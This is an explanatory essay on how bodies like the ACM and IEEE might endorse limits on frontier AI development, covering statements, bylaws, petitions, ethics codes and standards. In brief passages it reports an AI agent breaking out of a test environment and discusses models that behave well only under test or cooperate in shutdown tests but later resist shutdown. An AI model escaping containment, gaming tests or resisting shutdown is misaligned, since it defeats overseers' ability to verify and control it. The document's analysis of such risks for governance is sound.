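# Professional and scientific societies and limits on frontier AI development

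## What a society's endorsement is, and who has called for limits so far

Professional and scientific societies are organisations that people join, or are elected to, because of their work. Computer scientists join the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), physicians the American Medical Association (AMA), and lawyers the American Bar Association (ABA). The Royal Society in London and the National Academy of Sciences in Washington elect eminent scientists. Many of these societies now publish on artificial intelligence, often on how their members should use it. A newer question is whether any would back limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building their successors. Limits here are caps, conditions or halts on building more capable systems, not rules on how a hospital or a court may use the AI it already has.

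So far, calls for such limits have mostly been open letters, which collect signatures. Unlike an open letter, a society has bylaws, an annual meeting and a way to propose amendments, and its positions normally stand until it votes to change them. Strictly, an endorsement is a decision by the body that the society's rules authorize to speak for all of it. This may be a board, a council or a house of delegates (a representative assembly that votes on policy). A committee's paper usually commits only the committee, and a president who signs a letter as a private person commits nobody else.

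### Three kinds of body

The most common kind of society is the voluntary professional association. Physicians can practise in Ohio without joining the AMA, and programmers need no one's permission to write code, so these associations depend on fees from members who can leave at any time. They act mostly by issuing statements, lobbying legislators, filing court briefs and publishing codes of ethics. Some also write technical standards that whole industries adopt, as the engineers' association IEEE did with Wi-Fi. Their heaviest penalty is expulsion, which does not stop a member from working in the profession.

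Unlike voluntary associations, compulsory licensing bodies can end a career. In about thirty American states a lawyer must belong to the state bar to practise (a "unified bar"), and in Britain a doctor needs a licence from the General Medical Council. Such bodies have less freedom to take political positions, since people who are required to join can object when their fees go to politics. They also seldom reach the people who build frontier AI, few of whom need a licence. The American council that writes engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because too few people took it.

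A national academy is a small body whose members choose new members for distinguished research. Its influence comes from advice, and it has no power to license or compel anyone. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 on the understanding that it would investigate questions for any government department that asked. Its main product today is the consensus study, a report written by an appointed committee and reviewed by outside experts before the academy issues it in its own name. An academy can also make public statements through its council or president, but it lobbies far less than a trade or professional association.

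Campaigners for limits on a dangerous technology have sought the support of such bodies before. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, drafted the call that launched the Nuclear Freeze campaign, which demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its organisers looked for existing groups, including churches, unions and professional circles, because these already had mailing lists, regular meetings and reputations. Doctors were especially useful. When members of Physicians for Social Responsibility compared the number of burn beds in a city with the number of burn victims one bomb would produce, listeners heard as expertise what they might have heard as politics from a peace activist. The parallel is limited, because Physicians for Social Responsibility was an advocacy group of doctors, and much of the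 professional support for the Freeze came through groups like it, which did not first have to win over the sceptics in an established association.

### The five steps of endorsement

A headline saying that engineers or doctors "back limits on AI" could refer to anything from advice on chatbots to a ban. The possibilities can be divided into five steps, illustrated here with invented example sentences.

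1. Guidance on members' own use. "Members who draft reports with AI tools must check every figure before they sign."
2. Principles for developers. "Companies that build advanced AI should test it for dangerous behaviour before release."
3. Support for enforceable duties on developers. "Congress should require independent safety audits of every frontier model and fine any company that refuses one."
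4. Support for a cap or conditional halt. "Governments should forbid the training of any model more capable than today's best until independent evaluators have shown that people can reliably shut it down."
5. Obligations on members not to take part. "A member who knowingly helps to train a model above the agreed limit violates this society's code of ethics."

Principles are easy to tell apart from enforceable duties, because a company can be penalized for breaching a duty but not for ignoring a "should" in a code of principles. Enforceable duties and a conditional halt are harder to tell apart, because both may involve safety tests. The difference is that a company under a duty may build but must comply while it does so, whereas a conditional halt bars everyone from building until somebody has shown that the condition holds.

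A society also doesn't have to take the steps in order. The AMA's code of ethics forbids physicians to take part in executions, which is a fifth-step obligation, but leaves each physician's opinion of capital punishment to personal conscience. An engineering body could in principle forbid its members to do some kinds of AI work without taking a position on what governments should prohibit. The scale also doesn't measure how many members agree or whether anyone in power listens.

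### The calls for limits

The best known of them is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence is AI that would substantially outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signers want a conditional halt, the fourth step, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

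Anyone who wanted a society to adopt this text would face some drafting problems. The statement's preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's launch announcement, dated March 2026 on its website, says "most" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Since AI already outperforms people on many cognitive tasks, the choice of word could determine whether the prohibition applies to the next model or a later one. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that a broad scientific consensus exists. Governments already ask national academies for judgments of that sort, but the signers did not ask any scientific body to make this one. Nor does the statement say how to measure public buy-in, although the institute published an opinion poll on the same day.

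Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said in Hardin's announcement that the demand is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it". Tegmark's description is more accurate if the test is what the demand allows by default, since nobody could build until the conditions were met. But a cautious board would find Russell's reading easier to pass, and members on both sides of a debate would quote whichever description suited them.

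The number of signatures, each from a person who filled in a form, varies by date and source. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported more than 1,000 on the morning of the release. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page *Artificial Intelligence*, which lists its open letters, gave a total of 134,015 with no breakdown. It is unclear whether the increase came from three months of new signatures or from the inclusion of other petitions.

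*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) comes from a narrower group, whose members all work at companies that build frontier AI. It argues that these companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country will slow down alone while its rivals press on. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down now. On the five-step scale, this request falls short of support for a cap because it would put no duty or ceiling on any developer, though it would make a cap possible later.

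The list grew quickly, from 1,134 signers on the day of publication to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They include senior leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Still, 267 of the 1,134 withheld their names. Where a professional society holds a secret ballot, people who fear for their position can vote in it. Some who would not sign a web page might plausibly do so.

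The published comments carry a notice that their authors write in a personal capacity. OpenAI went further and made a statement as a company, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In it, the company acknowledges that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world has to control its pace, and offers to help build the mechanisms for doing so.

Four months later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, credited to its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and the company itself. Altman and Brockman want the frontier companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the plan as having two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve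 and human abilities grow, and a company that wants to pass a threshold must first show that it has enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Roughly, a model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor on perplexity. They think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they do not say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. The proposal has the form of a fourth-step proposal, a cap with conditions for raising it, but so far it amounts to an invitation to competitors. A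 society that endorsed it as it stands would be endorsing a cap whose level has not been set.

On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment. Heads of state issued a joint call for control of frontier models in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' appeals at the United Nations that month and pressed for practical solutions.

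### Whether any society has signed

All of these calls came from individuals, companies and politicians. Professions took part only through their members, as in 2023, when a group of doctors asked for a moratorium in a medical journal. Organizations had a way to sign the superintelligence statement, since its campaign toolkit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, includes a template to which people signing "on behalf of an organization" can add a logo. But the signatories named in Hardin's announcement are all people.

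On 3 November 2025 the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, which certifies specialists in privacy and access to information, posted *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on its website under its own banner. The post reproduces the call for a prohibition, lists famous signatories and puts their number at more than 65,000. The council does not say that it signed the statement, that its board voted on it or that it agrees with it. Publicising the statement does not reach even the first step of endorsement.

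The closest thing to a real institutional endorsement came in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles, one of which repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with the same two conditions. Organisations could endorse it by name, and a few hundred did, including two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Unions represent occupations, but they exist to bargain over pay and conditions, and their members have jobs to protect from AI, so their support means something different from a scientific society's. Two other endorsers, the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association and the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, are closer to professional societies. A few small occupational associations have therefore endorsed a conditional halt, but as one item in a long package that also covers child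 safety, monopolies and legal personhood for AI. Endorsers could also attach reservations, and the Project Liberty Institute noted that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

The ACM, the IEEE, the AMA, the ABA, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the national academies were not on the list in May 2026. One principle is especially relevant to the AMA and the ABA, because it would hold AI systems that do the work of doctors or lawyers to the same duties of care and loyalty. Their absence is weak evidence of opposition, since two months is a short time for a body that decides policy at an annual or half-yearly meeting, and signing means agreeing to all 33 points. Still, the contrast with the unions is significant. The American Federation of Teachers signed, as did its president, Randi Weingarten. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice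 University, signed and listed his membership of two national academies, but neither academy signed.

Researchers have begun to put pressure on the academies. In September 2026, mathematicians expressed "extreme concern" at the pace of AI development and urged the Royal Society to declare an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Their request is not a statement of the Royal Society's own position.

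## The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM)

The Association for Computing Machinery is closer than the Royal Society to the people who build AI. Computing pioneers founded it in 1947, and it reports having more than 100,000 members, over half outside the United States. It publishes research, runs conferences and gives the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The 2018 award went to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but LeCun, who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, did not. ACM members would disagree in the same way about a proposal for limits.

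The ACM speaks through several bodies with different levels of authority. According to ACM's *About Governance*, a 16-member Council is at the top. Under it, a Technology Policy Council oversees one policy committee for the United States and another for Europe, and a further committee produces TechBriefs, short bulletins for policymakers. Nearly everything the ACM has published on advanced AI comes from these policy bodies. In the US committee's annual report, ACM (2024) warns that the committee's positions are its own and not necessarily the association's, so they do not bind the whole society.

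### What the policy bodies have said

In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the US and European committees jointly issued nine principles for algorithmic systems, including transparency, security and minimizing harm. The committees had in mind software that makes or recommends decisions about people for governments and companies (ACM, 2022). On 27 June 2023, the Technology Policy Council issued principles for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It kept the nine, revising four, and added four new ones on limits to use, ownership, control of personal data and correction of errors.

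The ACM's strongest language about generative AI is in the opening of the 2023 text, which ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) reproduces. The council writes that the technology could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice". It therefore asks for great care in researching and developing these systems, as well as in using them. Someone drafting a motion for a conditional halt could quote both phrases, because the argument for a halt usually needs those two premises.

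The council drew a milder conclusion from them. It wants law and regulation to limit the deployment and use of generative AI where necessary to minimize harm, and it would not let a high-risk system operate without adequate safeguards and human oversight. *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a hierarchy of risk levels from unacceptable to minimum. In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), Jeanna Matthews distinguished having ChatGPT write a poem, or smooth prose on a subject the user knows well enough to check, from certain high-risk uses that she and her co-authors wanted regulated.

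So the 2023 text is mainly a set of principles for developers (the second step of endorsement), with some support for enforceable duties (the third). It stops short of a cap because its risk levels depend on how people use a system. Under such a scheme, a more capable model is no more restricted than a weaker one if both are used to write poems. A company could also train a very dangerous model and keep it for its own research, a case that worries campaigners for limits on frontier AI.

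A TechBrief on generative AI by David Leslie and Francesca Rossi followed that summer. They argued that rapid commercialization posed large-scale risks to individuals, society and the planet, and that reducing these risks would take a rapid, internationally coordinated response. According to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023), they also wanted controls in proportion to the risks a company's products pose, legal liability for irresponsible practices, and regulation at every stage from design to deployment. According to the TechBriefs committee's report for the same year (ACM, 2024), the series is meant to inform policymakers, not to advocate specific policies. The brief's support for enforceable duties would therefore be overstated if it were quoted as the ACM's demand.

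The June 2026 TechBrief covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It identifies four gaps in policy on governing agents and proposes remedies. These proposals carry no more of the association's authority than the 2023 brief did.

The US committee has published steadily on particular uses of AI. Of the eleven policy documents it produced in the year to June 2024, seven dealt with AI. They covered federal agencies' use of it, copyright, election campaigns, drug development, national priorities, the detection of AI-generated content, and the G7's draft principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. Only the last is aimed directly at the companies that build frontier models. ACM's *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023) announced the detection statement, in which the committee told schools and employers that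 no detector was dependable enough to be the sole basis for a life-altering decision. The statement is a good example of what the committee does best, which is to give a technical judgment about a product from people who know how it works. It comes close to guidance on use, the first step.

No ACM statement appears to discuss human extinction or call for a pause in building more capable models. The closest its policy bodies have come is to mention "catastrophic harm". All of these texts predate September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that whether to slow frontier AI was the dominant question in American technology policy that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The US committee's usual work is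 commenting on measures like these. Supporting the bills would be an ordinary third-step position, while supporting Florida's request would mean backing a conditional halt for one company.

### Two earlier requests to stop

The US committee has asked people to stop using a technology before. Ahead of the 2020 elections, it joined other experts in a letter calling on every governor and state election director not to use any form of internet voting. The ACM apparently saw this as consistent with the committee's neutrality, since it reported the letter on the same page where it called the committee's work "entirely non-partisan and apolitical". The letter relied on a detailed analysis by a centre at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which found that internet voting was not secure. The committee also had a standing subcommittee on voting, led by people who had studied the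 problem for years.

In June 2020 the committee went further and urged government and business to immediately suspend the use of facial recognition wherever it could foreseeably harm people's established rights. It had concluded that the technology too often gave results biased by race and gender. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on their own sales earlier that month, so the committee was asking government and the rest of the industry to follow them.

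These cases weaken the objection that a technical society cannot ask for a halt. The ACM did so when the defect was measurable, experts largely agreed about it, and the request concerned use. Nobody proposed to stop research on facial recognition. With frontier AI, the worst harms are forecasts, and eminent ACM members dispute them. However, Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pledged to slow down, so a committee could say, as in 2020, that it was asking for no more than some companies had accepted.

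### The ordinary route to a position

Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee on a subject such as AI, privacy or voting drafts each document. The wider committee, which had around 200 members in mid-2024, reviews the draft and comments on it. The executive committee and ACM's management give final approval.

The executive committee has five regular members: the chair, the vice chair, the previous chair and two members-at-large. The ACM's president appoints the chair and vice chair in odd-numbered years, after consulting the chair of the Technology Policy Council, and those two choose the members-at-large. The president, the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the policy director also sit on the executive committee by virtue of their posts. Ordinary ACM members can join a subcommittee with the chair's approval. They must contribute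 to its work but have no vote.

Someone who wants the ACM to support limits needs to persuade perhaps a dozen people rather than a membership of 100,000, and those people can act within weeks when a government asks for comments. But any one of several of them can quietly stop a draft, and members outside the committee would probably never learn that it had existed. Because the committee aims for consensus, a determined minority can also soften a text long before anyone votes.

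Managers, who take part in the approval, have to consider the association's finances and its relations with industry, and some of the companies that build frontier AI are ACM benefactors. Google, for instance, paid for the increase in the Turing Award to $1 million in 2014. There is no evidence that such support has shaped any policy statement, but a manager reading a draft that called for a cap on Google's models would probably think of it.

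Opponents could cite the ACM's statement that it provides "independent, nonpartisan, and technology-neutral" resources to policymakers, since a cap on one class of models is hard to describe as technology-neutral. Supporters could answer that the internet voting letter was no more neutral. The ordinary route is more likely to produce a narrower text, such as one asking Congress to require independent safety tests of frontier models, which a subcommittee could write as technical advice.

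### Bylaw 10 and a vote of the members

Members who cannot get a draft through the policy committee can instead raise the subject by petition. The *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* allow petitions on a "question of importance," which may be any question about the association's policies or public position. A proposal that the ACM support a conditional halt to frontier development clearly qualifies. The person who submits the petition becomes the lead petitioner and handles formal dealings with the association.

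Bylaw 10 then allows for either a consultation or a vote. In a consultation, the secretary/treasurer writes to all members for their views, collects replies for 30 days and presents them to the Council. The bylaw does not oblige the Council to agree with the members. A vote follows the stricter rules of Bylaw 12, and its result decides the question. Campaigners would therefore have to make clear in the petition that they were asking for a vote.

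The number of signatures depends on Article 6 of the ACM's constitution, which Bylaw 10 relies on. The bylaws require one percent of Members for comparable actions, namely nominating a candidate for president or challenging the closure of a special interest group. The arithmetic below assumes the same share for a question of importance.

Only Professional Members who have paid their dues can vote on such a question. Professional membership requires a bachelor's degree or two years' full-time experience in computing. Students and people who belong only to a special interest group cannot vote, and the ACM's published membership total does not list them separately. If 60,000 members can vote, the one percent threshold is 600 signatures. A five percent threshold would require 3,000, which would be much harder for volunteers to collect without access to the membership list. Unlike an open letter,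 the petition counts only members' signatures.

If the petition succeeds, members receive a ballot by email and have at least 30 days to return it. If one in ten votes, 3,001 of the 6,000 votes would carry a yes-or-no question. That is about five percent of the members eligible to vote. Bylaw 12 sets no minimum turnout, so the result would stand, although opponents would certainly point out how few members had backed it.

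The default rule is a plurality, so when a ballot has more than two options, one can win without a majority. Suppose 2,300 members vote for a conditional halt, 2,200 for enforceable safety duties and 1,500 for the ACM to take no position. The halt wins with 38 percent, although most voters chose something weaker. Whoever writes the ballot also has considerable influence over the result. If the Council had offered only a halt or no position, the 2,200 members who preferred safety duties would have decided the vote. If it had offered only safety duties or no position, members could not have voted for a halt.

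The Council also sets the mailing date for a referendum, or instructs the Elections Committee to set it. It can extend the time for returning ballots, and it breaks ties. It can temporarily suspend a bylaw requirement by the same majority it needs to amend one, if the motion lists what it suspends, why and for how long. A hostile Council could use these powers to delay a vote, though this would do some damage to its reputation. It could not easily do so unobserved, because any member may attend Council meetings and join the discussion.

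The ballot would also protect employees of AI companies who are wary of signing in public. According to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, members vote in ACM elections through a secure site run by an outside firm, using a personal PIN. Signing the petition is less private, but these employees can leave that to 600 other people.

The ACM has faced similar pressure before. In 1969, campaigners who wanted it to oppose the Vietnam War collected 320 signatures in New York against the military's use of technology, according to Collective Action in Tech.

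### Changing who sits on the Council

Members could also try to elect a Council that favours limits. They vote for the president, vice president and secretary/treasurer every two years and for seven members-at-large, who serve four-year terms. One election notice in Communications of the ACM listed the three offices and five at-large seats. A slate that won all of those would hold eight of the Council's 16 seats, and the new president would appoint the next chair of the US policy committee.

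The obstacle is time, since the next chance is the 2028 election. The Nominating Committee proposes candidates by November of each odd-numbered year, and petitions for additional candidates, signed by one percent of Members, must arrive before 31 January of the following year. Frontier AI may be very different by 2028, and a candidate who ran only on limiting it would also have to persuade members who care mostly about publishing fees and conferences.

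The ACM's 37 special interest groups might be easier to influence than the ACM as a whole, because they are smaller and affiliates can vote in them without full ACM membership. The bylaws of ACM SIGCAS, the group on computers and society, allow one percent of its voting members to propose an amendment, but the amendment needs higher-level approval before members vote on it. No special interest group may commit the ACM's name to an outside organisation without permission. A group could therefore host a debate on limits to frontier AI, and perhaps publish on the subject, but it could not sign a declaration on the ACM's behalf on its own authority.

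### What the Code of Ethics asks of people who build frontier AI

The ACM already sets standards for individual conduct in its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, last revised in 2018. The code applies to all ACM members, special interest group members and recipients of ACM awards, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Its principles are part of the ACM's bylaws, as Bylaw 15, and explanatory guidelines accompany them.

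Principle 1.2 is "Avoid harm." Its guideline adds a duty to report signs of risk in a system, and says a professional may have to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. Principle 2.5 calls for thorough evaluations of computer systems, "including analysis of possible risks". Its guideline goes further than anything in the 2023 principles. It calls for extraordinary care with machine learning, and says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people should either reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use or not deploy it. Principle 3.1 makes the public good the central concern in all professional computing work, and its guideline explicitly includes research.

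Together, these clauses give critics of frontier development a respectable case. The companies admit that they cannot fully predict what their next models will do. Critics would argue that, if the harm could be catastrophic, a member who trains such a model is not avoiding harm, has not evaluated the risks adequately and is not putting the public good at the centre.

A member at one of those companies would have good answers, though. The guideline to 2.5 permits deployment with frequent reassessment, which the companies say they do, and it concerns deployment, not training. The member might also believe that careful people should build the technology, and that quitting would leave it to others. The code's preamble supports this kind of weighing, since it describes the code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and calls for balancing several principles. Nothing in the present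 wording makes taking part in frontier work a violation in itself, so the code does not reach the fifth step, an obligation to stay out.

Enforcement would probably be weak in any case. Under principle 4.2, violations are inconsistent with membership. Anyone can send a complaint to the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics, and the most severe penalties are expulsion and exclusion from the association's events and publications. These penalties are serious for an academic whose field publishes with the ACM, but they matter less to people who train frontier models, because other organisations run the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

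The code is more likely to have influence through interpretation. The ethics committee has published invented case studies to show how the principles apply, including one about automated weapons. A similar case study could describe a team asked to train a model that its own evaluators cannot assess. Though modest, it would show members what the society thinks a conscientious engineer should do and give a worried employee something to show a manager. The Council could go further by amending Bylaw 15 to add a principle against such work, but antitrust law restricts what a professional body may write into its ethics code.

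### Whether computing should accept limits

Members have argued for decades about whether the ACM should do more than inform the public. In the 1980s many wanted it to take an active part in legislation. They pointed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which depended on software that some leading computer scientists thought nobody could make reliable. Others wanted the ACM to explain the technology and leave the politics to others. The present policy committees are a compromise, in which the ACM takes positions through a small body that speaks on its own behalf.

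Debate about AI in Communications of the ACM has mostly been about regulation, and for a long time even the advocates of regulation wanted to leave research alone. In December 2018 the magazine printed two opposing articles. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that governments should regulate applications of AI but not the research field. Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer, both then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, replied that regulators should allow the greatest possible space for innovation. Neither argument involved limits on how capable AI systems might become. The ACM's 2023 principles, which emphasise deployment and use, are close to Etzioni's position.

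The code makes the public good paramount, but Moshe Vardi, who edited the magazine for almost a decade and later signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, argued in a 2022 column that many ACM members work for companies whose business harms the public, above all those that depend on surveillance and advertising. Vardi argued that the profession could not treat ethics as a matter for individuals while ignoring what their employers did.

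Applied to frontier AI, Vardi's argument is harder to dismiss than a general appeal for regulation because it starts from a commitment that every ACM member has already made. It is also more demanding, because a computer scientist can support a government cap without changing jobs, while someone who accepts Vardi's reading has to ask whether to keep working for a company building the systems the cap would forbid. Many ACM members work for such companies, or hope their students will, so a motion based on his argument would probably lose votes that a motion addressed to governments could win.

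## The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)

Employers matter at least as much in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose members design the chips, power systems and networks that frontier AI runs on. It is about four times the size of the ACM. In 2019 it claimed 422,000 members, over half of them outside the United States, in more than 160 countries (Wang, 2019, *Tech group eases stance on Huawei as Beijing lashes back*). Like the ACM, it publishes journals and runs conferences. It is also a major developer of technical standards, and one of those standards could become part of a limit on frontier AI even if the IEEE never endorsed the limit.

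### Ethical principles and the 7000 series

The IEEE started work in 2016 on *Ethically Aligned Design*, a framework for people who build autonomous and intelligent systems, according to IEEE's *AI, Data and Governance*. The finished 2019 edition has eight general principles, including respect for human rights, accountability and guarding against misuse. It is addressed to developers but is not binding, so it belongs on the second step of endorsement.

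The drafts of 2016 and 2017 also had a chapter on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable, and that safety is harder to add late in a design than early. The 2019 edition has no such chapter, but IEEE members who want the organization to take a position on the dangers of frontier AI could start from the draft text.

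The 7000 series of standards grew out of the same project. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how a design team can find out what the people affected by a system value and turn this into requirements that it can check. Other standards in the series deal with bias, privacy and fail-safe design. IEEE 7001 grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for each of several groups, such as users and accident investigators, so that a buyer or regulator can name the grade it requires. These standards are far more detailed than a list of principles, but developers are free to ignore them, which keeps them on the second step. The IEEE Standards Association, which writes the IEEE's standards, says it had put more than 100 AI-related standards into an international exchange by July 2025. None of them appears to limit how capable a model can be.

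### What IEEE-USA has asked for

IEEE-USA, the unit that lobbies for the American members, has gone a step further and asked for enforceable duties, the third step. Its board adopted its main statement on the subject, *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, on 17 November 2023. *Effective Governance* asks the government to legislate so that designers, developers and deployers are accountable for the harm their systems do, to stop them from gaining immunity from liability, and to require audits of automated decision systems.

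Two of IEEE-USA's recommendations matter more for frontier AI than its general demand. The first is proper vetting of any system likely to cause harm "regardless of its use context", whereas the ACM's 2023 principles sort systems by how people use them. This would cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research. The second is to develop ways to identify features of AI systems that could make tests mislead decision makers, which would cover a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Neither recommendation would stop anyone from training a model, and the same statement calls for more investment in AI so that the United States remains competitive.

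Four months earlier, in a reply to the White House, IEEE-USA (2023) had suggested registering and licensing certain high-risk systems to ensure that they meet specific standards before deployment. Licensing is closer to a conditional halt than auditing is, because a system stays off the market until it is licensed. But the proposal would apply only to deployment, and the November statement does not repeat it.

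Neither the IEEE as a whole nor IEEE-USA appears to have taken a position on frontier models in 2025 or 2026. IEEE-USA's *Priority Issues* (2025) calls for American leadership in AI, full funding of the CHIPS and Science Act, and federal regulation that protects the public "while fostering a robust AI industry". The same phrase appeared in IEEE-USA's four AI priorities in 2017, as IEEE reported them at the time. On 23 June 2026, weeks before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, IEEE-USA (2026) urged a House committee to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would give more researchers access to computing power for AI. Smaller units have kept to guidance on AI in their members' own work, such as the guidance that the board of the Professional Communication Society approved in December 2025 (IEEE ProComm, 2025).

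### Who may speak, and how one position travelled

Only the IEEE's Board of Directors can approve a position for the whole membership. IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026) allows units such as IEEE-USA and the technical societies to issue their own positions within their region or subject, provided these do not conflict with the global ones. The most relevant technical society is probably the IEEE Computer Society, whose Board of Governors approves its statements. Any unit's position must also pass the Global Policy Caucus, a volunteer panel that advises the president and the Board and had 17 members in 2026.

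IEEE-USA's November 2023 statement began in its AI Policy Committee, one of five policy committees that *IEEE-USA Space Policy Committee* (Pellish, 2025) lists. The committee was revising an older text that IEEE-USA was already citing in 2022. Judging by a summary in the library of NIGP (2023), an association of public purchasing officials, the older version put an AI-capable public and workforce first among its aims. The 2023 version starts with the design of safe and competitive systems.

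Under the procedure in IEEE-USA's *Policy Positions*, a draft that the committee has approved goes to the vice president for government relations and the Government Relations Council. Staff then do a communications review, and the IEEE-USA board decides. If a draft touches another unit's work, such as standards, that unit must be consulted during the process. The published statement carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the IEEE.

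A supporter of limits would find this route harder to enter than the ACM's. The AI Policy Committee is full and is not seeking new members, according to IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees*. The rules in IEEE (2017) let a director, the policy committee or a major unit propose a global position, but do not give that right to individual members or to a petition. Under the same rules, the IEEE and its units should normally issue a statement only if it has broad consensus among members or acknowledges the views of a significant minority. The rules suggest a white paper instead, which may set out the options and their risks but may not recommend an option.

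Under these rules, a position statement expires on 31 December after the third anniversary of its approval. If that rule still stands and the board has not renewed the November 2023 text, it will lapse at the end of 2026. Whoever drafts its replacement will have to decide whether to mention frontier models, and a sentence about them in a routine renewal would be easier to pass than a separate statement calling for a cap.

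### How engineers make a standard

A standard goes through a more open process. A committee asks the IEEE's Standards Board to authorise a project, and a working group then writes the draft, usually over several years. Anyone with an interest who meets the rules may state a position, explain the reasons for it and have the group consider it. People with a direct stake may also appeal. IEEE PCIC (2025), the procedures of a committee for the petroleum and chemical industries, includes these rights among the fundamental principles of IEEE standards.

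The finished draft goes to a ballot. The voters must represent a balance of interests, such as makers, users and government, and no category may dominate. At least 75 percent of them must return a ballot, and at least 75 percent of the yes and no votes must be in favour. IEEE SA (2019) also requires the drafters to consider and answer every comment from the public review. After the Standards Board approves the standard, the IEEE publishes it. Engineers can later amend it, and it becomes inactive if they do not revise it within ten years.

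### What a standard could add to a limit

A cap on capability needs a measure that everyone calculates in the same way. Altman and Brockman proposed using perplexity, on which better models score lower, but the score depends on how the text is divided. Suppose a model gives a passage of 1,000 words a total probability of 1 in 2^3000. That is an average of 3 bits per word, so the perplexity is 2^3, or 8. But models read text in pieces called tokens, many of them shorter than a word. If the company counts 1,500 tokens in the same passage, the average is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 2^2, or 4. A limit that forbade scores below 5 would permit this model if perplexity were calculated per word and forbid it if perplexity were calculated per token.

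A standard could specify the unit of measurement, the test passages, who keeps them secret so that no model trains on them, and whether a model may look things up before it answers. The working group could decide all of this without agreeing that a cap is a good idea.

Standards could help to verify safeguards in a similar way. Suppose the condition for passing a threshold is that people can reliably shut a model down. If testers succeed in all of 300 attempts, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. For the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 successes in a row. A standard could specify how many trials a claim of reliability needs, under what conditions, and who should run them. It could not easily deal with a model that cooperates in tests and resists shutdown later, because the calculation holds only if the trials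 resemble real use.

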